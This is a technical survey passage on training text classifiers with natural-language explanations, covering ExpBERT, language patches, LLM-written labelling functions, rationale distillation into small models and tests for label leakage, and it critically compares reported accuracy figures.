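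A parser limits what annotators can usefully write. "They went on a honeymoon" is good evidence of a marriage, but a parser built for words and distances can only search for that phrase. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) replaces the parser with a BERT model already fine-tuned on a large dataset for textual entailment, the kind of task found in e-SNLI. Its explanations are statements about the task as a whole, with placeholders for the two names, such as "{o1}'s husband is {o2}". For the Ridsdale sentence, the system fills in the names and pairs the sentence with "Joan Ridsdale's husband is Gordon". BERT then turns the pair into 768 numbers.

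Spouse has 40 such statements, which yield 30,720 features for each sentence. A small neural network learns to classify from these features and from similar ones computed from a short description of each possible label. BERT stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change during training on the task. The label-only baseline also uses a frozen BERT and the label descriptions, but not the explanations.

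This choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, repeated the comparison but fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, as most people do. The table gives both teams' F1 scores, with Cui and Chen's in the last two rows.

| Method | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, no explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
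| Frozen BERT plus parsed BabbleLabble rules | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| Frozen BERT plus the new statements, parsed | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| ExpBERT with one probability per statement | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| ExpBERT | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| ExpBERT with random words in the statements | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned BERT, no explanations | 75.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned ExpBERT | 76.0 | 56.9 | 67.0 |

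Explanations helped the frozen models. ExpBERT beat parsed rules by 5.2 points on Spouse and 2.7 on Disease. The parser got almost nothing from the looser statements, which shows that the results depend heavily on the interpreter. Most of the gain on Spouse came from using varied explanations. Ten ways of stating that two people are married added 2.3 points, while statements about children, engagements, relationships that rule out marriage and other clues added a further 8.3. On Disease, six features from a database of known links between chemicals and diseases raised the score from 52.4 to 59.1, a bigger gain than the explanations had given.

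On TACRED, ExpBERT with 128 explanations and 23,000 labels matched the baseline trained on 68,000 labels alone. Murty and colleagues report a twentyfold reduction in labels on Spouse, although their rounded counts, 2,000 against 22,000, give a factor of eleven. Each explanation took a minute or less to write, so the 128 for TACRED took at most about two hours. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves after sampling 50 labelled examples of each class, which for TACRED's 42 labels could mean reading up to 2,100 sentences.

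When Cui and Chen fine-tuned BERT, explanations no longer reduced the number of labels needed at any training size they tried. Explanations raised the score by 0.5 points on Spouse and 0.2 on TACRED, and lowered it by 0.9 on Disease. With RoBERTa, explanations lowered the score on all three tasks. They also made training 20 to 32 times slower, because the model has to process each sentence once per explanation. Fine-tuned BERT without explanations beat frozen ExpBERT by 12 points on Spouse. Frozen ExpBERT scored higher only on TACRED, by 1.1 points.

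Cui and Chen also replaced words in the explanations at random, and with fine-tuning, completely random explanations did about as well as real ones. They conclude that explanations help by giving the model extra context to adjust, whatever its meaning. That seems too strong. With fine-tuning, the real explanations barely beat the label-only baseline, so random words had little benefit to match. With a frozen model, Murty and colleagues found that random words lowered the score on Spouse by 7.1 points. Cui and Chen closed that gap by letting the network tune the random words' numerical values, but the tuning used the labels of 22,055 sentences. Someone with only a few hundred labels could not count on doing the same. Murty and colleagues also found that random explanations did not help on Disease, whereas Cui and Chen found that they still did. The safer conclusion is that these explanations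 add little when a team has thousands of labels and can fine-tune.

### Correcting a classifier that already works

Explanations may be more useful after training, when a developer notices a particular kind of mistake. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, studied corrections such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Such a patch should apply only when its condition holds, whereas a search-and-replace rule would also change a review that mentions a real bomb.

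Each patch has a condition $c$ and a consequence $q$. One part of the network, the gate $g$, estimates the probability that the condition holds for text $x$. Another part, the interpreter $I$, predicts a label from the text together with the consequence. The final prediction mixes this with the original model's output $f$:

$$\mathrm{Fix}(x)=g(x,c)\,I(x,q)+\bigl(1-g(x,c)\bigr)f(x)$$

Suppose the patch is "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". For a two-star review, the unpatched model gives an 80% probability of a positive label, and the gate gives a 90% probability that the patch's condition holds. The patch assigns zero probability to a positive label, so the patched probability is $0.9\times0+0.1\times0.8$, or 8%. If there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate score.

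The gate and interpreter learn from reviews generated from templates. Many contain made-up words such as "wug", whose meaning changes from one example to the next, so the network can get these right only by using the patch. Without this technique, accuracy on tests that required the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

A handful of patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2% on restaurant reviews containing slang. Accuracy on reviews that mention stars rose from 93.1% to 94.5%. When the Spouse classifier was tested on sentences from a different source, seven patches together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, although six of them lowered it when used alone. The gate's probabilities were too high or too low, but it usually ranked the patches in the right order, so a wrong patch did less damage when a better one was available.

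Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the star reviews and the Spouse test, but only 16 on the slang reviews. As fine-tuning on those 16 went on, though, accuracy fell on a control set that used the same words literally, such as a review in which police find a bomb, while the patched model stayed at 100%. The patches also depended on some labels, because the developers looked at 10 to 20 of the model's mistakes before writing them.

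### Explanations in place of labels

*CLUES* has 36 real and 144 artificial table problems, and a model trains on some of them before solving others from explanations alone. Its method, ExEnt, extends entailment features. For a mushroom and the explanation "a mushroom is poisonous if it has pungent odor", an entailment model scores whether the mushroom's properties support, contradict or are neutral towards the explanation. The support score counts towards "poisonous", the contradiction score counts towards the other labels, and the neutral score is split evenly. ExEnt averages the results over all the explanations for the task.

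On the real problems, ExEnt's accuracy was 18% higher in relative terms (for example, 59% rather than 50%) than that of a RoBERTa model without explanations. Simply adding the explanations to RoBERTa's input did not help. For ExEnt, the researchers also had to mark by hand which label each real explanation mentioned and whether it asserted or denied that label.

People found this hard too. The workers who wrote explanations after studying about 15 labelled examples got 64% of test items right, and others who read only the explanations got 55%. Much of what people know about a category is only usually true, and about half the human explanations contain words such as "usually" or "most". In the artificial problems, such words erased ExEnt's advantage over the model without explanations. BabbleLabble's voting model handles unreliable rules better because it estimates from the data how often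 each one is right, but it needs many unlabelled texts and several overlapping rules to do this.

### Language models that write the rules

Some recent systems use a language model to write the labelling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) includes a prompt template for generating functions based on keywords or text patterns from sentences with their correct labels. The prompt limits each function to ten keywords or patterns and favours general patterns over specific ones. In effect, the model explains the labels in code. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) tests code-generating models in the same role and describes the results as promising compared with functions designed by people. *DALL* (2026) keeps people as the authors but replaces free text with a structured form, in which a user groups stretches of text, assigns labels to the groups and chooses a way to combine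 them, such as a majority vote. The form avoids the ambiguity that BabbleLabble's filters had to deal with.

Model-written rules do not reliably beat a few labels. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier systems that generate such rules, ALCHEMIST and DataSculpt, with a small neural network trained on about 1.5% of each dataset. Each method's score was the F1 of its labels multiplied by the share of texts it labelled. On AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, the network trained on 1,800 labels and scored 0.81, against 0.58 for ALCHEMIST and 0.47 for DataSculpt. The network also beat both on spam text messages, Yelp reviews and clickbait headlines. ALCHEMIST beat the network on film reviews and financial texts, and narrowly on YouTube comments. The network had 87 labels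 for the financial texts and 18 for the YouTube comments.

Lam and colleagues propose EXPONA, which scored 0.87 on AG News and beat the small network on all of these datasets. GPT-4.1 writes its keyword rules from only a description of the task and the names of the labels. But EXPONA also trains up to 40 small classifiers on the labelled examples and uses them as rules, letting them abstain when they are unsure. The comparison with the other systems therefore doesn't isolate the value of the written rules.

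A language model can also answer questions about each text, which removes the need for rules based on keywords. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features for a task, such as whether a news item contains sports terminology. The same model checks each text for all ten, and logistic regression learns a weight for each feature. Over 15 rounds, the model receives the classifier's mistakes and a measure of how much each feature helps, and proposes replacements for the weak ones. A new set replaces the old one only if it scores better in cross-validation, which tests it on held-out training examples.

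The table gives accuracy on three tasks. GoEmotions involves sorting online comments into seven emotions, and HELOC involves predicting from credit reports, written out as text, whether borrowers are at risk of default.

| Method | AG News | GoEmotions | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 |
| Ten features, written once | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Ten features, revised over 15 rounds | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
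| Claude Haiku 4.5 labelling directly | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

On the credit reports, Haiku labelled about 80% of borrowers as at risk when only half were. The revised features gave it thresholds to check, such as whether revolving debt exceeds 40, and the logistic regression learned from 400 labels how much each one matters. The other results are weaker. Each test split had only 100 items, so the margin of error on a single split is about nine or ten points, and the revised features' 2.3-point lead over direct labelling on GoEmotions could easily be chance. The only baseline trained on labels alone counts words. Butler and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned encoder, the comparison that removed most of ExpBERT's advantage.

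### Labels that no short rule captures

On AG News, reducing an article to ten yes-or-no answers also loses useful information. Haiku scored more than eight points higher when it read the article and chose a category than when it first reduced the article to ten answers. Similarly, replacing the 768 numbers ExpBERT uses for each statement with a single probability lowered its score by 2.6 to 5.1 points. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no features are a bottleneck on fine-grained tasks.

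Emotions are hard to identify from phrases. One GoEmotions feature detects sarcasm from a negation followed by a positive word, as in "not great", but people also write "not great" when they mean that something was bad. Ten features of this kind gave 41% accuracy on seven emotions. Rules work better for relations between people because a word such as "husband" is often enough to identify the relation. That may be why these methods had their largest gains on Spouse and TACRED.

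Explanations of sentence pairs, such as those in e-SNLI, are even harder to turn into rules, because one like "Not all babies are blonde" rarely yields a rule for any other pair. ExpBERT checks whether a sentence entails an explanation, and Murty and colleagues leave open how to interpret explanations for tasks where that relationship does not hold. Language patches are also limited, because the system applies only one at a time. It cannot combine "caviar is a kind of food" with another patch about what makes caviar bad, even when judging a review requires both facts.

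## Training the model to produce the explanation as well as the label

Labelling rules, entailment features and patches all require a program that can interpret an explanation. Training the model to write the explanation as well as the label avoids this requirement. After training, the model only has to produce the label, so it takes no more compute to run than a classifier trained on labels alone.

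### The combined loss

A model that writes text gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, based on the input and the tokens before it. The explanation therefore has a loss of the same kind as the label, and training minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal L=-\ln p(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(e_t\mid x,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ its label and $e_1,\dots,e_T$ the tokens of the explanation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives the label-only baseline. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "neutral" for the baby item and 0.1 to each explanation token. The label loss is 0.69 and the explanation loss is 2.30, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the total is 1.84.

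The explanation term in the loss can improve label prediction only through the weights that both tasks share. To write "Not all babies are blonde", the network has to detect that the hypothesis adds a hair colour, and the label prediction might then use the same information. But much of the explanation loss concerns wording, and predicting the wording better may not help the classifier.

Two formats are common. In the joint format, the model writes the label and then the explanation as one text, such as "neutral, because not all babies are blonde", and the user can stop generation after the label. In the two-task format, each training example appears twice, and an instruction word before the input specifies whether the model should write the label or the explanation.

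The joint format can implicitly set a very large $\lambda$, because training usually averages the loss over all the tokens the model has to write. If the label is one token and the explanation is 30, the label gets 1/31 of the weight, which is the same as setting $\lambda=30$ in the formula. The two-task format has the same problem unless the two losses are averaged separately.

### Models that learned to explain but not to classify better

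Camburu and colleagues used a recurrent network to turn the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers. A small classifier predicted the label from these numbers, and a second recurrent network wrote the explanation from the numbers and the label. Because the explanation loss was summed over many words, it was much larger than the label loss, so they weighted the label loss by $\alpha$ and the explanation loss by $1-\alpha$. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ and kept 0.6, which gave the best validation accuracy.

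Even with the best weight, validation accuracy was 84.37% with explanations and 84.30% without, and the two models were level on the test set. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly, but the researchers judged only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct. Since it usually failed to state the reason for a label, it had probably not learned much from the explanations that the classifier could use.

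In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of T5 with up to 11 billion parameters. T5 is a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another. They put the word "explain" in front of a film review and trained the model to answer "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For examples without an explanation, they left out the word and trained on the label alone. On e-SNLI, human raters accepted 90% of the largest model's explanations, compared with 78% of the dataset's own.

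The large model's accuracy on e-SNLI was 92.3%, above the previous best of 91.6%, but a different model set the earlier record, so explanations may not be the cause of the gain. The only clear comparison with a T5 of the same size trained without explanations is on MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. The version trained to give explanations, which in MultiRC are highlighted parts of the passage, had an F1 of 86.6, one point below the 87.6 of the version trained without them.

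In a more informative test, Narang and colleagues kept all the labels in e-SNLI but cut the explanations from about 550,000 to as few as 100. Accuracy stayed roughly constant, so nearly all of the explanations had contributed nothing to it. The same happened on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but many of the human explanations there are nonsense. One annotator explained why ink goes in a printer with the words "health complications", and raters accepted only 16% of the dataset's explanations. The e-SNLI result is harder to dismiss, although a model trained on half a million labels had little room to improve.

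### Explanations written by a larger model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, suspected that the crowd workers' explanations were the problem and had GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, write them instead. They showed it seven questions with human explanations and tried three ways to get more. In the first, GPT-3 reasoned its way to an answer, and the researchers discarded its explanation if the answer was wrong. In the second, they gave GPT-3 the correct answer and had it write a justification. The third used the first method but switched to the second when GPT-3's answer was wrong.

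The student was a T5 with about 220 million parameters, trained on two tasks. The first was to answer the question directly. The second, depending on the format, was to write the explanation alone, the answer and then the explanation, or the explanation and then the answer. At test time the student only answered. All nine combinations of explanation source and format beat the label-only baseline on all three datasets, and they usually differed from one another by a point or less.

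The table gives accuracy for the best combination on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA (elementary science).

| Training questions | CommonsenseQA, labels only | CommonsenseQA, with explanations | OpenbookQA, labels only | OpenbookQA, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 28.3 | 32.9 |
| 400 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 43.7 |
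| All (9,741 and 4,957) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 60.7 |

The researchers chose the weight on the explanation loss separately for each training size. With 50 questions, the best setting gave the explanations nine times the weight of the labels. With 400 questions from CommonsenseQA, the best setting gave the labels slightly more weight than the explanations. This fits the theory that outside information helps most when labels are scarce.

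But the smallest training sizes understate how much labelled data the method used. Tuning the weight used development sets of 1,221 and 500 labelled questions, far more than the 50 in training. For CommonsenseQA, the reported scores also come from the development set, because the test answers are not public. The explanation method was apparently tried with nine values of the weight on the same questions used to score it, while the baseline had no such weight to tune. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, has the same problem, and its development set has only about 229 questions, so the best gain of 2.5 points amounts to about six questions. OpenbookQA has a separate test set, which makes its gains more reliable.

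Li and colleagues also stress that a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with explanations beat GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA. It scored 82.5%, while GPT-3 scored 80.8% with its best prompt and 73.0% after fine-tuning. However, the same T5 trained on labels alone scored 81.8%, so it beat GPT-3 even without explanations.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on four datasets, two of them for classification. ANLI contains sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI but harder, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. The main teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the student was again a T5 with 220 million. The table gives the student's accuracy after training on each full dataset with human labels.

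| Training target | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Two tasks, explanations from a 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, explanations from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| One text, PaLM's explanation and then the label | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

The six-point gain on ANLI is the most convincing. The gain on e-SNLI is 1.1 points, and the margin of error for a single score is about 0.6. SVAMP has only 800 problems, so its margin of error would be more than three points even if all of them were test items.

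The two-task student beat the label-only baseline with an eighth of the labels in e-SNLI, a quarter in ANLI, three quarters in CommonsenseQA and four fifths in SVAMP. The e-SNLI figure probably reflects how little extra labels help at that size, since gaining one point on a nearly flat learning curve takes a very large number of labels. An eighth of e-SNLI is still about 69,000 sentence pairs, and PaLM had to write an explanation for each.

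Hsieh and colleagues also compared the two methods without any human labels. PaLM labelled the data for both, so the baseline lacked only PaLM's explanations. The explanations still helped on all four datasets. On ANLI, the gain averaged across three student sizes was 13 points with PaLM's labels and 8 with human labels.

In the last row of the table, the student writes the explanation before the label, and most of the benefit disappears. Other papers report worse results. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), this order lowered ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.734 to 0.604, and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports losses on some tasks.

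### How much the label counts

Putting the label before the explanation does not guarantee a gain. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats on Chinese-language tasks. A large commercial model, Hunyuan-turbo, received the correct label for each training text and explained it. The students were versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average scores over five tasks, including topic classification, stance detection and reading comprehension, when the student outputs only a label.

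| Student size (billions of parameters) | Labels only | Label, then explanation | Two tasks, one average over all tokens | Two tasks, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.4 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| 7 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| 32 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

Only the format with separate averages beat labels alone at every size. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the weighting problem described above, where long explanations outweigh a short label. Equal weights on the two averages worked best. The joint format also did worst relative to labels alone on commonsense reading comprehension, the task with the longest explanations. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 77.3 on that task with the joint format and 89.5 with labels only.

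This may not be the whole reason, because the researchers didn't test a joint format that gives the label token extra weight. Without that test, they can't separate the effect of the format from that of its weighting. With the right weighting, the gain also shrinks in larger models, from 3.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.3 at 7 billion and 0.4 at 32 billion.

Explanations helped more on tasks that the student had not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained models on every task except one and tested them on that one. For the 0.5-billion-parameter student, explanations raised the score on reading comprehension from 28.2 to 39.4 and on a test of Chinese linguistics from 26.9 to 41.1. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but explanations helped in every comparison. This may be because an explanation of why two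 questions are equivalent teaches something more general than the label "matched", which has no meaning outside its own task.

### Rating conversations

Shah and colleagues report the widest set of gains on a rating task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student, Mistral-7B, to rate the naturalness, completeness and relevance of conversations from six collections: chatbot conversations, two sets of assistant replies (one that people had preferred and one they had rejected), questions about Amazon products, conversational quizzes about passages, and film dialogue. For each collection, they trained the student on 10,000 conversations and tested it on 5,000 others.

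Three language models, rather than people, each rated these conversations using four prompts, giving every conversation twelve ratings and twelve explanations. The average rating became the target score, and one of the three models merged the explanations into a single text. The training loss covered the score and the explanation, while the test loss covered only the score.

Models trained with explanations had lower test loss in all 18 combinations of collection and quality, partly because the label-only models were trained for too long. The label-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the data, so their test loss rose while the loss of the models trained with explanations stayed flat. A team using labels alone would normally stop training when overfitting began. After a single pass, explanations still lowered the squared error in 17 of the 18 combinations, by about 23%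 in the median case. The two methods tied on the remaining combination, naturalness on the conversational quizzes, where the average absolute error was slightly worse with explanations.

The same three models supplied the training scores, the test scores and the explanations, so a lower test loss means that the student got better at predicting those models' average score. The explanations could also help it copy their mistakes. But the gain is not just imitation of the teachers, because after one pass the models trained with explanations also had a lower squared error on the 500 conversations that experts rated, measured against the experts' ratings, for every collection and every quality.

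The gain against human ratings varies by quality, though. For models trained on a mixture of all six collections, explanations lowered the error for naturalness by a third and for relevance from 0.0205 to 0.0152, but for completeness only from 0.0151 to 0.0147. The expert set includes only conversations on which two raters agreed exactly about all three qualities, which leaves out the difficult cases. Shah and colleagues report losses and rating errors, not accuracy, so it is hard to tell how many conversations would get a different rating.

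Measured against the experts, the average of the twelve ratings had a squared error of 0.0310 for naturalness. Oddly, the label-only student trained on such averages had a lower error, 0.0175. A student can be more accurate than its teachers by smoothing out their random errors, but a gap this large might also mean that the researchers computed the two figures differently.

The order of score and explanation also affects what the test measures. Shah and colleagues do not say which came first. If the explanation did, the test loss might measure how well the student predicts a score after reading the teachers' explanation of it, which would be label leakage. That seems unlikely, because explanations that leak the label as much as those in e-SNLI should have cut the error by much more than a quarter.

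### Noise or content

Some of the benefit may not come from the reasons the explanations give, since in the same study, training with words drawn at random from real explanations also beat training on labels alone. Drawing the words only from explanations with the same score worked better, but not as well as using the real explanations.

Words drawn from all the explanations carry no information about a particular conversation, so their benefit supports the researchers' view that the extra words act as regularisation, which keeps a model from overfitting. They might also familiarise the model with the task's vocabulary. The further gain from words that match the score seems to come more from repeating the information in the label. If "robotic" and "repetitive" appear mostly in explanations of low scores, for example, predicting those words gives the student more practice at telling a low-scoring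 conversation from a high-scoring one.

Other results from Shah and colleagues fit the reading that explanations act as a regulariser. Explanations cut to the first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full text, and the merged explanations tend to open with a verdict. Explanations of how confident the teachers were in the score helped as much as explanations of the score itself. It remains uncertain how much of the gain comes from regularisation, because the researchers did not test the label-only model with stronger ordinary regularisation, such as more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

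Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested the content of explanations more directly. They trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, to produce the label followed by an explanation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. One question in QuaRel, a dataset about simple physical comparisons, asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The teacher's explanation is that bodybuilders typically have more strength, which could help them throw faster. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three students.

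| Text after the label | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Full explanation | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| The same words, shuffled | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| The 15 most influential tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Those 15 tokens, shuffled | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Up to 15 words chosen by people | – | – | 73.4 |
| 15 words similar to the label | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

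The researchers found the influential tokens by estimating how much each token of an explanation changed a model's prediction of the label. For the baseball question, these included "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". These few words worked slightly better than the whole explanation, and their order hardly mattered, but words that merely resembled the label gave no benefit. Explanations with random parts hidden still gave some benefit until more than 60% of the tokens were missing.

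So a student that only has to output a label needs words that link the text to the label, not a well-formed argument. A highlight provides those words when they are already in the input, but here the useful words often came from outside it. For example, "strength" does not appear in the baseball question. The words that people picked on QuaRel might have helped less because they left out many of the tokens that the influence scores picked from the same explanations.

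These gains may overstate how much explanations help. On OpenbookQA, the explanation added 12 points on average, whereas Li and colleagues gained between 1.4 and 3.0 points with T5 students of four sizes. The label-only baselines may have been weak. Phi-1.5 scored 56.8% with labels alone, below the older GPT-2 at 60.2%, and Wadhwa and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults because they wanted to compare explanations, not reach the best score. Any extra target can improve accuracy more when the label-only model is badly trained.

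It is also unclear why the label-first joint format helped here and hurt in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. The explanations in the English study averaged only 36 tokens, so the label may have made up a larger share of the training loss. The tasks also differ. The question about the pitcher depends on a fact that it doesn't state, while a stance or topic is usually visible in the text, so an explanation adds less.

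Studies of the models' intermediate layers have not settled how explanations help. Wadhwa and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both turned the output of these layers into word probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the right label a high probability in earlier layers if it had trained with an explanation after the label. For 80% of the items that every version got right, that probability passed 0.6 by layer 32, compared with layer 44 for the label-only model. Shah and colleagues found roughly the opposite in Mistral-7B. With explanations, its probabilities were more spread out in layers 26 to 31 and usually more concentrated in the last layer, 32, which they interpret as a sign of fuller deliberation. The models, tasks and measures differ, but if explanations can make the probabilities concentrate on an answer either earlier or later, neither pattern is good evidence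 of why accuracy improves.

Studies that vary the quality of explanations suggest that training on wrong ones makes a model less accurate. *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025), on detecting mental disorders, found that student models were generally more accurate when raters or metrics scored their teachers' explanations more highly. This is a correlation across pairs of teachers and students, so a better teacher could have helped in other ways. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) instead varied the share of accurate explanations in the training set. Students improved as that share rose, but only up to a point, and more varied explanations also helped. Its tasks include tracking objects that people swap, which takes several steps of reasoning, so the benefit of accurate explanations may be smaller in ordinary classification.

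These findings are compatible with the success of shuffled explanations. A shuffled explanation of the baseball question still contains "strength", while a fluent but wrong one might mention intelligence and teach the student the wrong link. But the teacher does not have to be the largest model available. On ANLI, Hsieh and colleagues gained 4.6 points with explanations from the 20-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain from PaLM, which is 27 times its size.

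## Giving the classifier an explanation as input, and the risk of label leakage

A classifier can also take as input an explanation of the item it has to label. Whether this helps depends mostly on who or what wrote the explanation, and with what information. The e-SNLI annotators were given the correct label and asked to justify it. A language model given only the premise and hypothesis doesn't have the label, so it can at best explain its own prediction.

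Na argues that an explanation a model writes from the item alone adds no information about the label. If the writer has seen the label, the explanation can contain all the information in the label. The classifier's accuracy may then rise simply because it copies the answer from the explanation, which is label leakage.

### How an explanation gives away the label

The explanation "Not all babies are blonde" leaks the label through its wording. It follows the template "Not all X are Y", which annotators use when the hypothesis adds a detail that the premise leaves open. A classifier can learn to predict "neutral" whenever it meets this template, without using the premise or hypothesis, so it would make the same prediction if "Not all dogs are brown" were attached to the pair by mistake. Explanations of contradictions also have typical wording, such as "therefore they cannot be sitting".

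Explanations can also leak the label by stating the answer. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the CoS-E explanations for CommonsenseQA by showing crowd workers each question with its correct answer. One question is about what people do during their time off work, and its explanation includes the answer, "taking trips". In the first version of the dataset, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer.

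An explanation can leak the label and still be good, since it is hard to explain why a pair is neutral without implying that it is. Leakage becomes a problem when researchers treat the resulting gain in accuracy as evidence that the classifier has improved at the task.

### Testing for leakage

The simplest test for label leakage is to train a classifier on the explanations alone. Camburu and colleagues found that such a classifier is right almost 97% of the time on e-SNLI. Rajani and colleagues ran a similar test on CoS-E, in which BERT chose among three answers. It scored 63.8% with only the question and the choices. With the explanation and the choices but no question, it scored 84.5%, about 21 points higher. With all three inputs, it scored 89.8%.

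Crowd workers who saw only the explanation picked the same answer as the annotator just 52% of the time. But BERT had trained on thousands of these explanations and could learn the annotators' habits, so explanations that seem safe to human readers may still leak the label to a trained model.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a test that separates leakage from the rest of an explanation's effect. They train a T5 model, the simulator, to predict another model's answer $\hat y$ from the item $x$ and that model's explanation $\hat e$. During training they sometimes remove the item or the explanation, so the simulator also learns to predict from either one alone. If it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking ($k=1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k=0$). The score for each group is the average change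 in the simulator's accuracy when it reads the explanation as well as the item:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of the group, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator predicts correctly from the information after the bar and 0 otherwise. For human explanations, the annotator's label replaces the model's answer. The table gives an invented worked example with 100 items.

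| Group | Items | Correct from the item alone | Correct from item and explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 92 | +18 |

The explanations seem to add 18 points on average, but leaking explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 25 points and the others lower it by 10. The plain average is high because leaking explanations are four times as common. The leakage-adjusted score weights the two groups equally, which gives $(25-10)/2=7.5$.

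By this measure, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E leak the label. Their leakage-adjusted scores were 4.3 points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E, so they help beyond giving away the answer. The e-SNLI score is less reliable than it looks because half of its weight comes from the 3% of explanations that don't leak, or about 300 test items.

The leakage measure is also rough. A simulator that guesses at random among three labels is right a third of the time, and each correct guess counts as a leak. The measure misses some leaks too. Three of the researchers judged 600 explanations by hand and found 428 that leaked, but T5 had marked 87 of those as non-leaking.

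People tend to prefer explanations that leak. When crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. Keeping only the best-rated explanations would therefore select for leakage. Hase and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why models learn so little from human explanations, since a model can pick up the leaked answer and ignore everything else.

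### Human explanations in training and at test time

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, measured how the effect depends on when the classifier sees an explanation. Let $A_{s\to t}$ be the accuracy of a model trained in setting $s$ and tested in setting $t$, where $E$ means with human explanations and $0$ means without. Their metric, Treu, adds two gains over the label-only baseline:

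$$\mathrm{Treu}=(A_{E\to E}-A_{0\to 0})+(A_{0\to E}-A_{0\to 0})$$

The table gives the accuracy of a T5 model on five datasets. ECQA has longer explanations for the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA, and ComVE asks which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations at test only | Explanations in training and at test | Treu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 0.591 |
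| CoS-E, five choices | 60.8 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.5 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | 52.7 | 94.9 | −0.284 |

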